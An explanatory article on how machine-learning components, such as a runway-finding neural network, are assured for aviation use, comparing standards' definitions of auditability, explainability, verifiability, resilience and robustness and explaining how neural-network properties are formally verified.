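# Auditability, Explainability, Verifiability and Resilience in the Assurance of Machine-Learning Systems

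## What does it mean to assure a system that was trained rather than programmed?

In machine learning, engineers collect examples instead of writing rules for the software to follow, and a training algorithm adjusts the software's internal numbers until its outputs on those examples are close to the correct ones. When a mistake could injure someone, an engineer or a regulator has to decide beforehand whether the system deserves trust. They tend to look for four properties: outsiders can examine the system (auditability), people can understand its outputs (explainability), someone can check whether it meets its requirements (verifiability), and it copes when something goes wrong (resilience).

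Civil aviation has unusually detailed rules for deciding whether to trust software, and its engineers have spent several years working out where those rules don't fit software produced by training.

### Assurance and the assurance case

Assurance means justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system meets stated requirements. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), notes that this falls short of a guarantee. Some of the evidence concerns how people built the system and whether they followed the method they claim. The rest concerns the finished product and comes mostly from tests. How much evidence is enough depends on the risk. A fleet of airliners that will cross the Atlantic for decades needs far more than a handful of machines that will run for a week. Assessors should also try to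 make the system misbehave, and in Dstl's view, anyone who finds no negative evidence probably hasn't looked hard enough.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which checks that those requirements are right for the intended use. Suppose a specification calls for a warning if an aircraft's landing gear is still up below 500 feet. Verification establishes that the warning sounds under those conditions, and validation establishes that 500 feet leaves the crew enough time to respond. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) point out in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that machine-learning engineers use "validation" differently, to mean the repeated checks that a development team runs during training to tune the training algorithm.

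Test reports don't amount to assurance until someone explains what follows from them. An assurance case is a written explanation that consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument leading from the evidence to the claim. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) presents one for a hypothetical system that would keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Three cameras feed three neural networks, and a flight computer compares their estimates. Somewhat simplified, the claim is that nothing in the network component can endanger the aircraft. The argument is that engineers have listed every way the component can fail, and that a requirement on either the component or downstream equipment deals with each failure. The evidence is the list, plus proof that the equipment meets the requirements. One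 requirement, for instance, is that the flight computer must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

A sceptic can look for weaknesses in the case once it is written down. Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove such a list of failures complete for a system that operates in the real world. The disagreement alarm also won't go off if all three networks make the same mistake, which is plausible if they were trained on the same images.

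### How aviation assures ordinary software

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sorts software into levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. Developers have more objectives to meet at the higher levels. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, count 43 objectives for verification alone.

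Much of that work depends on a chain of records. Developers start from high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, refine them into low-level requirements precise enough to code from, and then write the code. At each step they record which item came from which, so that a reviewer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it and a line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. At Levels A, B and C the links extend to source code, according to Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development*, while at Level D developers only need to trace to the high-level requirements.

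Take the landing-gear warning again. A programmer writes one line that tests two conditions (gear up, height under 500 feet) and another that sounds the warning. A reviewer can hold both lines against the requirement and see that they match. Testers then derive their test cases from the requirement, not from the code, and measure how much of the code's structure those cases exercise. There are several grades of this:

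- Statement coverage needs only one test here. With the gear up at 400 feet, every line runs.
- Decision coverage needs a second test in which the warning stays off.
- Modified condition/decision coverage, the strictest, needs tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself. Gear up at 400 feet gives a warning, gear down at 400 feet gives none, and gear up at 600 feet gives none.

*Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) gives the purpose of coverage analysis as showing either that the tests are adequate or where they need refining, so a high score is not the aim in itself. Suppose the program also contains a line that silences the warning in some maintenance mode, and no test drawn from the requirements ever reaches it. Either somebody forgot to write a requirement or the code does something nobody asked for, and either problem is worth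 knowing about before the aircraft flies.

The standard leaves implicit part of the argument that ties all these objectives to safety. NASA researchers later wrote out that argument as an assurance case in a project for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The argument depends heavily on people being able to read every link in the chain.

### A network that finds the runway

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) works through a harder case in its 2024 concept paper, which sets out what the agency expects from companies before it approves machine learning in aviation. The case is a visual landing guidance system from the company Daedalean, for small aircraft landing on hard-surface runways by day and in good visibility. A camera on the aircraft's nose takes pictures, and conventional software converts them to colour images of 512 by 512 pixels. A neural network then finds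 the runway in the image and works out its geometry. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training. People marked the four corners of the runway in every training image, so this network learns to turn a picture into four points.

More conventional software then calculates where the aircraft is relative to the runway, smooths the estimate from frame to frame, and shows the pilot how far the aircraft has strayed sideways or vertically from the glide path, much as a radio-based instrument landing system would.

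The network is the learned component of the system, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. EASA's breakdown of the system lists 22 functions, from receiving electrical power to signalling that the crew should abandon the landing, and the network performs two of them. Whether the network's errors cause harm depends on the rest of the system, so one can't tell if a corner that is ten pixels off is dangerous without knowing what uses it. In the version that Daedalean flew, the guidance only goes to a display and the pilot decides what to do, but EASA still assumes that failures could be "hazardous", one step short of catastrophic. The agency would expect worse failure conditions if the same network, with its weights unchanged, were connected to an autopilot.

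Paul and colleagues hold that analysing a model in isolation isn't sufficient. A network will sooner or later be given an ordinary image unlike anything in its training data and get it wrong. No requirement on the network can rule that out, so something downstream may have to catch the error.

The images a network can handle depend on its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is designed to work. For the landing system, the parameters include altitude, glide slope, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, and the brightness and contrast of the image. The team uses these parameters to decide which images to collect, and later as a reference for monitoring in flight.

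Paul and colleagues' results for the centre-line system illustrate what can happen outside the domain. They report on five small networks trained on different sets of flight-simulator images. The one trained only on afternoon images had an average squared error of about 3.3 on new afternoon images and 69 on night ones. The fifth, trained on morning, afternoon, overcast and night images, had an error of about 16 at night, which is much lower but still four to six times its error in any of the daytime conditions. Adding night images to the training set therefore doesn't by itself put night inside the domain, and someone still has to measure how well the network performs at night.

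### What training changes

In 2019 two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint committee to find out whether standards like DO-178C could accommodate machine-learning components. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), was subtitled "Statement of Concerns". The committee later summarized how machine learning differs from conventional software development in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Humans design conventional software for other humans to read, and its source code traces back to functional requirements. With machine learning, the machine develops a low-level design that people can't directly understand and that doesn't trace to any functional need.

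A trained system is hard to assure partly because its requirements cannot all be written down. An engineer can specify that the network shall place each runway corner within so many pixels of its true position, but not what a runway looks like from every angle, in every light, with tyre marks and patches of repair. The labelled images supply that part, which is why Dstl describes training data as partially expressing requirements. A misplaced label is then an error in the requirements, and a kind of runway that never appears in the images is a missing requirement, though no reviewer will find it by reading a document. Some requirements must still exist apart from the data, because if the dataset were the whole specification, there would be no basis for calling it wrong.

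Tracing requirements to the implementation is also a problem for a trained network. The code that runs the network is easy to trace and review, but the same code could run a network that recognises cats. This network finds runways because of its weights, which the training algorithm set automatically. Dmitriev and colleagues say it is practically impossible to map the values of the weights to particular functions, which they call the traceability issue. A reviewer therefore cannot tell which requirement a given weight serves, or search the network for a part that does something nobody asked for, as the maintenance-mode line did.

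A joint report by EASA and Daedalean, quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". This means that engineers can say how often the corners land within tolerance on images like the ones they tested, but usually can't show from the requirement and the code that the corners will do so on the next image. The arithmetic in a frozen network of this type still gives the same output for the same image every time, and EASA's guidance covers only models whose weights developers freeze before approval. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* seems to misread the phrase when it treats the network's output as non-deterministic by design. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, states more clearly that the outputs are neither random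 nor unpredictable.

Structural coverage fails because the network passes too easily. Its code is a fixed sequence of arithmetic with hardly any branches, so any image, even an irrelevant one such as a photograph of a car park, executes essentially every line. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage. An unreached line was a clue in the landing-gear program, but coverage provides no such clues here because no lines go unreached.

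How much these problems matter depends on how serious a failure would be. Dmitriev and colleagues show that a frozen network can meet every objective at Level D. They treat the trained network as if it were the low-level requirements, and Level D has no objectives for those, so the traceability problem does not arise. The approach is clever, but it works mainly because Level D demands so little. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) attempts Level C, the next level up, with a network for airport signs, and the problems return. It finds no relevant metric for how well tests cover the low-level requirements, and it sets statement coverage aside as unrepresentative. The landing system could contribute to failures in the "hazardous" category, which correspond to Level B, one level above C.

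Traditional methods still apply to the camera driver, the display and the rest of the conventional software, but the Statement of Concerns, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report it, concluded that they are not sufficient on their own. Evidence for the network itself has to come from the quality of the data, the conduct of the training, and performance on images that the network has never seen. Daedalean's team, for example, split its data by runway and by landing, so that the network couldn't score well merely because it had seen the same runways before. Engineers must also test the version that flies, because the aircraft's computer is smaller than those used for training and may do the arithmetic slightly differently. The committee's replacement standard for such components was still in development in mid-2026, with a target of December.

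For the runway network, auditability means that an accident investigator from outside the company could establish which images, labels and training runs produced the network on board. Explainability means that someone can give a pilot or an engineer an understandable and true account of why the network put a corner where it did. Verifiability means that someone can determine, by proof or measurement, that the corners are accurate enough throughout the operational design domain. Resilience means that the aircraft still gets usable landing guidance, or gets it back in time, after glare has blinded the camera or the network has locked on to the wrong strip of tarmac.

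## How do the standards define the four properties and robustness?

The same equipment on the same flight can meet one organisation's definition of resilience and fail another's. Definitions of the other three properties have similar problems, so the exact wording matters before anyone tries to measure these properties. The comparison also includes robustness, which roughly means maintaining performance when inputs or conditions vary, because it overlaps with resilience.

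### Where the definitions come from

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) defines the four properties and robustness in a single list. The paper comes from a working group in DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme, that included engineers from companies such as Airbus, Renault and the railway operator SNCF. The group first tried to work out how a designer's mistakes during training, such as starting with every weight at zero, could endanger the finished system. Training is so opaque that tracing these mistakes to their effect on safety proved intractable. The group therefore chose eight intermediate properties that would make a system easier to certify: the five discussed here plus data quality, maintainability and specifiability (whether someone can write down complete and correct requirements). These stand-ins for safety were agreed through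 expert discussion. The group considers them necessary but not sufficient, so a system could have all eight and still be unsafe.

Several other definitions come from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), usually known as ISO/IEC 22989, is a vocabulary for AI. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022) covers information technology in general. Dansk Standard's *Systems and software engineering* (2026) is the Danish edition of ISO/IEC 9837, a new standard on resilience. ISO/IEC circulated a draft of that standard as *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2024).

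EASA's concept paper has an annex of definitions. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), from the European Defence Agency, collects definitions from other sources and attributes those of explainability, resilience and robustness to the AI vocabulary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework.

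The table gives the decisive words, and a dash means that the document has no definition.

| Source | Auditability | Explainability | Verifiability | Resilience | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delseny and colleagues | "independent examination of the development and verification process" | behaviour "can be made understandable to humans" | "evaluate an implementation of requirements to determine that they have been met" | "continue to operate while an error or a fault has occurred" | global: intended function despite "abnormal or unknown inputs"; local: "equivalent responses for similar inputs" |
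| EASA | "assessment of the system's learning algorithms, data and design processes" | "understandable, reliable, and relevant information", with suitable detail and timing | – | the same words as Delseny and colleagues | performance "under all foreseeable conditions" |
| AI vocabulary, as the TAID Working Group gives it | – | "important factors that led to that decision" | – | "recover operational condition quickly following an incident" | performance "under any circumstances" |
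| Trustworthiness vocabulary, from ISO/IEC | – | – | part of the definition of trustworthiness | "maintain its functions and structure" and "degrade gracefully" | performance "under a variety of circumstances" |
| ISO/IEC 9837, from Dansk Standard | – | – | – | "provide required capability in the face of adversity" | "function correctly" despite invalid inputs or a stressful environment |
| NIST | – | "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" | – | "withstand unexpected adverse events" | the trustworthiness vocabulary's words |

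The international wording looks fairly settled. ISO/IEC's *Informationstechnik* (2025), a draft amendment to the AI vocabulary, adds terms such as "foundation model" and "prompt" but does not change the trustworthiness terms. The European version of that amendment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), is planned for publication in March 2027, and a second amendment has been in preparation since October 2025. The definition of resilience in ISO/IEC 9837 changed only from "when faced with adversity" to "in the face of adversity" between the draft and the published text. EASA, however, warns that its definition of explainability may evolve with the research.

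### Auditability

Only EASA and Delseny et al. define auditability. Delseny et al. require an independent examination, while EASA asks only that the system can undergo an assessment. EASA adapted its wording from the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which the European Commission's expert group on AI wrote in 2020. That list is a questionnaire that organisations use to assess themselves, which may be why EASA's definition doesn't include the word "independent". For assurance work, EASA defines independence as a separation of responsibilities, so that the people who wrote a requirement aren't the only ones who check it. This doesn't have to involve a separate company.

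EASA adds that a company can be auditable without publishing its trade secrets, and that record-keeping from the early design phase helps.

Both definitions of auditability focus on how people built the system. Read literally, either would allow a system to count as auditable even if it recorded nothing on its last flight. An investigator who wants to know what the runway camera captured in the minute before an accident needs recordings from the aircraft, which EASA covers separately, under data recording.

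The remaining documents define related ideas instead. The TAID Working Group lists traceability among its general engineering properties and defines it as the capability to track data and events from development to decommissioning. EASA defines traceability more narrowly, as tracking a piece of data through sampling, labelling, processing and decision-making. ISO/IEC's trustworthiness vocabulary defines accountability as being answerable for actions and decisions, and its definition of transparency for systems is little more than openness and accountability.

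None of these can replace auditability. A company could trace every training image to the person who labelled it and still refuse to let an outsider inspect the records. It could also name the manager responsible for the labels without keeping any record of how people made them. The documents don't agree on how traceability and auditing relate. EASA says traceability helps make a system auditable, while the TAID Working Group recommends periodic audits as one way to measure traceability.

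Delseny and colleagues later turned their eight properties into seven main challenges for certification. Auditability is not one of the seven, and they say only that the omitted properties can often be linked to one of these challenges.

### Explainability

Some definitions of explainability concern what produced an output, and others concern what a particular person needs to know about it. The definition that the TAID Working Group credits to the AI vocabulary is of the first kind, since it refers to the important factors behind a decision. NIST's definition, which refers to "mechanisms", is similar. EASA's definition is of the second kind, since it requires information that is relevant to the person, has the right amount of detail, and arrives in time.

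Suppose the runway network misplaces one corner because of tyre marks. An engineer investigating the error afterwards could identify an important factor from a map showing how much each region of the image influenced the corner's predicted position. A pilot 300 feet above the ground has no time to study the map. A short message that the network may have confused tyre marks with the runway edge would suit the pilot better, but it leaves out most of what the engineer needs.

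EASA divides explainability into two kinds. Operational explainability is for people such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Development and post-operations explainability is for developers, certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators, who want a very detailed view of the system's inner workings. The split seems right, and it means that anyone who calls a system explainable has to specify for whom.

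Delseny and colleagues define explainability more loosely, as the extent to which people can be made to understand the model's behaviour. Their favourable example is a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple tests. Listing these tests in order explains the answer, and the same list can serve as detailed requirements for the software. But a list of two hundred tests would hardly meet EASA's requirement for suitable detail and timing in a cockpit.

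An explanation can also be easy to follow but false. EASA alone explicitly asks for "reliable" information. The other definitions presumably rest on the assumption that explanations are true, which is risky when the explanation comes from a separate tool that only approximates the network.

The sources also differ on "interpretability". NIST uses it for what an output means in the context of the system's purpose, and "explainability" for how the system works. The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, as the TAID Working Group cites it, treats interpretability as a synonym for comprehensibility, explainability or understandability.

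### Resilience: one outage under four definitions

Suppose the camera develops a fault during an approach. The runway network produces no output for 40 seconds, then the camera restarts and the guidance returns. A small aircraft flying at 70 knots covers about 1.4 kilometres in that time. The network was resilient under some definitions but not under others.

| Definition | Was the network resilient? | What decides it |
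|---|---|---|
| AI vocabulary, via the TAID Working Group | Yes, if 40 seconds is quick | The definition sets no time limit |
| EASA and Delseny and colleagues | No | The network stopped operating during the fault |
| Trustworthiness vocabulary, from ISO/IEC | Perhaps | A clear "no guidance" flag would be graceful; a display frozen on old corners would not |
| ISO/IEC 9837, from Dansk Standard | Perhaps | It depends on what the requirements demand during a camera fault |

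EASA's "no" applies to the network alone, but its definition refers to a system. If the aircraft also carries a radio-based landing aid and the display switches to it, the crew never loses guidance and the larger system continues to operate. An assessor therefore has to state whether the verdict applies to the network or to the larger system.

The definitions also lead to different judgements about which design is better. Suppose one aircraft has a second camera that keeps the guidance going when the first fails, but has no way to restart the first. Another aircraft has a single camera that fails for 40 seconds and then recovers. The aircraft with two cameras is better by EASA's definition, but the one that recovers is better by the AI vocabulary's, because nothing on the other aircraft returns to working order. Most people would rather be on the aircraft that never lost its guidance, so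 recovery alone seems too narrow a definition of what matters during a landing.

ISO/IEC 9837 covers both ideas and adds another. It sets three objectives:

- Avoiding means eliminating or reducing exposure to adversity, for instance by replacing cameras before they wear out.
- Withstanding means resisting any loss of capability under stress. The runway network failed at this.
- Recovering means restoring capability after losing it. The network managed this after 40 seconds.

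According to the ISO/IEC draft, resilience traditionally meant recovering from a disruption. The meaning later expanded to include withstanding stress and, most recently, avoiding trouble altogether. Under the draft, a system is resilient if it achieves at least one of these three objectives. By that criterion alone, almost any device that reboots would be resilient.

The phrase "required capability" in the definition is stricter. A note explains that what a system has to do under adversity can differ from what it has to do normally. Suppose the system is required to flag a camera fault within a second and restore guidance within a minute. Then the 40-second outage is acceptable, provided the system flagged the fault in time. If the requirements instead rule out any loss of guidance below 200 feet, whether the outage is acceptable depends on the aircraft's height at the time. This is probably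 the most useful definition for an assessor, but it can't be applied until someone has written down those limits.

NIST's framework gives resilience two meanings within about a page. It first calls systems resilient if they can withstand unexpected adverse events, then describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after one.

### Robustness

In July 2022, ISO and IEC published their AI and trustworthiness vocabularies, which define robustness differently. In the AI vocabulary, a robust system maintains its level of performance under "any circumstances". The trustworthiness vocabulary uses the same definition but changes "any" to "a variety of", as ISO/IEC records in a source note. The original definition is impossible to satisfy, because a camera cannot find a runway when its lens is covered, for example. The revised definition is too easy to meet, because two kinds of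 weather would count as a variety of circumstances.

EASA chose an intermediate scope, "all foreseeable conditions", which it says covers the full environment that engineers assume for the system, including non-normal and emergency operation. Glare and rain on a camera lens would count. Someone still has to decide which conditions are foreseeable, and an accident investigator may well disagree with the designer.

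For a learned component, EASA splits robustness into two parts. One is generalisation, which means performing well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The other is performance in adverse conditions, and EASA lists several:

- An edge case has a rare value for one parameter of the operational design domain, for example an unusually steep approach.
- A corner case has rare values for at least two, for example a steep approach into a low sun.
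- An out-of-distribution input comes from different conditions than the training data.
- An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to fool the network. EASA imagines a person projecting images onto a runway so that a landing aid warns the pilot of an object there.
- A singular point is a place where the mathematics stops behaving well.

These definitions also implicitly differ on whether a robust system has to perform well. "Maintain its level of performance" requires only consistency. Under that wording, Paul and colleagues' centre-line network, which was trained only on afternoon images, is not robust because it did far worse at night, but a network that did equally badly at every hour would be. ISO/IEC 9837 excludes such a network by requiring the system to function correctly, as does the global definition from Delseny and colleagues by requiring it to perform its intended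 function.

Their local definition concerns small changes to a single input. If a network sorts images into classes, it is locally robust when any two inputs *x* and *x′* that differ by no more than a distance δ receive the same label. EASA writes a version for networks that output numbers, and calls it stability of the model:

‖*x′* − *x*‖ < δ ⇒ ‖*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)‖ < ε

Here *f* is the network, δ limits the change in the input, and ε limits the change in the output. For the runway network, the condition could require that brightening or darkening every pixel by up to one per cent never moves a predicted corner by more than two pixels. This is useful but doesn't show that the corners are correct, because a network that put them in the same four places in every image would also satisfy the condition, and it would be useless for landing.

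### Which property contains which?

The documents also arrange robustness, reliability and resilience in incompatible hierarchies. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, makes robustness a part of reliability, and NIST discusses it under the heading "valid and reliable". ISO/IEC 9837 instead classes robustness as a "means objective", an intermediate goal that helps a system become resilient. Delseny and colleagues list robustness and resilience at the same level. The TAID Working Group gives robustness its own entry and also includes robustness to adversarial inputs among the tests for reliability.

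The standards also treat resilience differently. ISO/IEC 25010, the general quality model for software products, doesn't include resilience among its nine main characteristics. The ISO/IEC draft places fault tolerance and recoverability under reliability. Fault tolerance is very close to what EASA means by resilience, and recoverability is very close to the AI vocabulary's definition, so the model treats both meanings of resilience as parts of reliability.

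The draft also compares resilience with dependability, the ability to perform as and when required. It describes all resilient systems as dependable, but not all dependable systems as resilient. It then cites a 2016 paper by Boehm and colleagues that treats dependability as one contributor to resilience.

Much of this is only a difference in labels, but it can distort an assessment. Following an older aviation guideline, EASA defines reliability as the probability that an item performs its function without failure for a specified period. By that definition, the 40-second outage is a failure, however quick the restart. If an assessor gives credit for the restart under reliability, the score no longer reflects how often the equipment fails. The opposite mistake is also possible, because adding a second landing aid may make the aircraft much safer without making the network any more reliable.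 And if robustness counts towards both reliability and resilience, an assessor can mistake one set of tests with blurred images for two pieces of evidence.

Robustness and resilience are easier to tell apart if robustness means keeping performance while inputs or conditions vary, and resilience means keeping or regaining the required service after a failure or fault. The boundary is still fuzzy, because a broken camera is a fault in the aircraft but may reach the network only as a strange image, which Delseny and colleagues would put under global robustness. Here too, an assessor has to say whether the claim is about the component or the whole system.

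### Is verifiability the same kind of property?

The documents apply verifiability to different things. For Delseny and colleagues, an implementation is verifiable if someone can determine that it meets its requirements. EASA has no entry for the word but uses it to define a correct requirement, which must be unambiguous and verifiable, among other things. The TAID Working Group's closest engineering property is testability, or how well people can set test criteria for a model and determine whether it meets them.

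ISO/IEC goes furthest by including verifiability in its definition of trustworthiness, the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A note gives examples of the characteristics of trustworthiness, including accountability, resilience, robustness and usability, but not verifiability.

We can test whether that special treatment makes sense by keeping the runway network fixed and changing the requirement. One requirement might be that the predicted corners fall within ten pixels of their true positions on 99% of a given set of test images. Anyone with the images and labels can check this. Another might be that they do so on every image the camera could take within the operational design domain. No amount of testing can settle that directly. The network is equally robust in both cases, but its verifiability differs.

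The size of the network also affects how easily a requirement can be verified. Delseny and colleagues describe a proof tool that worked on networks of moderate size, with eight layers of 300 nodes each, so an engineer can make verification easier by choosing a smaller network. A better tool could also make a requirement verifiable without any change to the network. Verifiability therefore depends on the requirement, the system and the methods available for checking.

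Robustness also depends on which conditions count, but once those are fixed, a network either keeps its performance or doesn't. Verifiability is a different kind of property because it concerns whether anyone can find that out, so ISO/IEC seems right to put it in the definition of trustworthiness. There is still a practical case for listing it separately, as Delseny and colleagues do, because engineers can design for it and may neglect it if nobody asks them to report on it.

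ISO/IEC's notes also include measurability and demonstrability by means of objective evidence in verifiability. Mathematical proof isn't required, so a success rate on runways the network has never seen can qualify as evidence. This matters for learned components because much of the evidence about them is statistical. The definition from Delseny and colleagues also allows statistical evidence, as long as the requirement itself contains a percentage.

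"Stakeholders' expectations" are broader than requirements, however. A landing-gear warning can meet its specification and still fall short of what the crew expects. Before anyone can verify that a system meets an expectation, they have to turn it into a requirement precise enough to check.

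## What can be proved about a neural network?

A trained network with frozen weights is a fixed mathematical function, so any precise statement about its outputs is either true or false. A proof can cover every image in some range, including images that no camera has taken. But a property must be written down before it can be proved, and this is hard for much of what people want from a network.

### Writing the property down

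Nobody can prove that "the network finds the runway", because nobody can state precisely what a runway looks like. The network's input is a list of 786,432 numbers, three colour values for each of 512 × 512 pixels. A formal statement would have to separate the lists that show a runway from all the others, and give the correct positions of the runway's corners for each. A network is trained for this task because nobody knows how to write such a statement. Specifiability is therefore poor here, as it is for most tasks that involve a camera.

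Engineers usually prove local robustness instead, by applying EASA's stability condition to one test image *x* at a time. Every image *x′* less than δ away from *x* must give an output less than ε away from the output for *x*. The distance between two images is usually the largest change in any single pixel value. Suppose the allowed change is one brightness step out of 255, and ε is two pixels. If the network places the runway corners in *x* within eight pixels of the hand-marked ones, proving the condition shows that it places them within ten pixels for every *x′*. This assumes that the change doesn't move the runway's actual edges in the image, which seems safe for one brightness step.

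The guarantee does not extend to other images. The international standard on such proofs, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023), describes this as the drawback of local properties. Proofs for a thousand test images cover only a small neighbourhood around each one, and the camera's next frame will usually fall outside all of them because the aircraft's movement shifts every edge in the picture.

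The neighbourhoods can be very small. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes test problems in which a robot's camera moves slightly indoors and the network must still recognise the object in view. The camera moves on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, which an aircraft at 70 knots covers in less than a millionth of a second.

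Global properties, which hold for all possible inputs, are easier to write when each input means something by itself. ISO/IEC's example is collision avoidance, which has also been the standard test case since Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) published *Reluplex*. They studied 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice. The system follows the one with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. A proof of this property covers every such encounter within the stated ranges, including those nobody has tested.

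### How a proof works

Most networks in this field use neurons called rectified linear units. ReLU(*z*) equals *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a network with two inputs and two of these neurons:

*y* = 1 − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

Both inputs lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and the property to prove is that *y* is always above 0. Trying a million points would give a million reassuring answers but no proof. Bound propagation instead pushes the whole range of inputs through the network, one layer at a time:

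1. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −0.6 and 0.6, and so does *x*₂ − *x*₁.
2. Each ReLU therefore lies between 0 and 0.6.
3. The output is at least 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2.

The bound of −0.2 is correct, but it is too loose to show that *y* stays above 0. Step 3 treats the two neurons as independent, so it allows both to reach 0.6 at once. This can't happen, because one reaches 0.6 only when *x*₁ is larger than *x*₂, and the other only when *x*₂ is larger than *x*₁.

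Branch-and-bound restores it by splitting the problem into two cases. If *x*₁ − *x*₂ is zero or more, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at most 0.6, so *y* is at least 0.4. If *x*₁ − *x*₂ is negative, the first ReLU is 0 and the same calculation gives 0.4. These cases cover every input, so *y* is never below 0.4 and the property holds.

Modern tools also get tighter bounds by enclosing each neuron between straight lines instead of in an interval. For *z* between −0.6 and 0.6, ReLU(*z*) never exceeds 0.5*z* + 0.3. If we use this line for both neurons, the sum of the two ReLUs is at most 0.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.3 + 0.5(*x*₂ − *x*₁) + 0.3. The *x* terms cancel, leaving 0.6, so *y* is at least 0.4 without any splitting. In deeper networks, the lines leave some slack at every layer, so the tools still have to split. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on this combination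 of linear bounds and branch-and-bound, running on graphics processors.

For the runway network, an engineer would start with one test image, allow each of its 786,432 numbers to vary by one brightness step, and use a tool to compute bounds on the eight coordinates of the four corners. If the bounds keep all eight within two pixels of their original values, this proves the property for that image. Otherwise, the tool splits the problem, tries again, and also searches for an image within the allowed variation that breaks the property, which would disprove it.

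### Why some proofs take too long

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it settles every case given enough time. Interval bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete, as the result of −0.2 showed. Adding branch-and-bound can make the method complete for networks of this type, because fixing each ReLU as on or off leaves only linear arithmetic.

Sampling is unsound, meaning that it can report a false property as proved. The competition entry SobolBox tries many well-spread inputs and reports a property as proved if all the outputs it finds satisfy that property. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers counted 33 of its verdicts as wrong on a set of 100 problems with known answers.

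Completeness can require an enormous amount of computation, because each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. If all 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network were undecided, there could be about 10⁹⁰ cases. Good bounds settle most neurons without a split, but a method that is fast for every network is unlikely to exist. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems, such as scheduling and logic puzzles, for which nobody has found one.

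A logic puzzle can be turned into a question about a neural network. Suppose a puzzle has yes-or-no variables *a*, *b* and *c*, written as 1 or 0, and one of its rules is "*a*, or not *b*, or *c*". The neuron ReLU(*b* − *a* − *c*) equals 1 when the rule is broken and 0 when it holds. If the network's first output is 1 minus the sum of one such neuron for each rule, it reaches 1 only when all the rules hold. A second output can rule out fractional inputs, since for *a* between 0 and 1, ReLU(*a*) − ReLU(2*a* − 1) is 0 only when *a* is 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution if and only if some input makes the first output 1 and the second 0, so a verifier that was fast on every network would be fast on every puzzle.

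However, NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The 100 problems that exposed SobolBox were puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables, and three tools solved them all. ACAS Xu has also become much easier to verify. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original proofs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47, so the network violates the property in about a quarter of cases. MathWorks now uses the task in a tutorial, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

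Difficulty also depends on how a network computes its function, so two networks that behave identically can differ in how hard they are to verify. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more neurons whose state is undecided. The best tool settled only 78% of a set that included problems rewritten in this way, some of them from ACAS Xu. Engineers can also train a network to make proofs easier, though this sometimes reduces its accuracy.

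### What the tools can settle today

VNN-COMP, the source of most of these results, has run every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits for a set of instances normally total at most six hours. α,β-CROWN, a tool from the University of Illinois and several other institutions, won in 2025. It settled 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the main track, or 95%.

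That figure overstates the field's progress on networks that process camera images. Two-fifths of the instances involved tiny sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, and the tool settled them all. All 124 of its failures involved images. The table shows its results on eight sets of problems, including some from a second track that fewer teams entered.

| Problem set, 2025 | Numbers in the input | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
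|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
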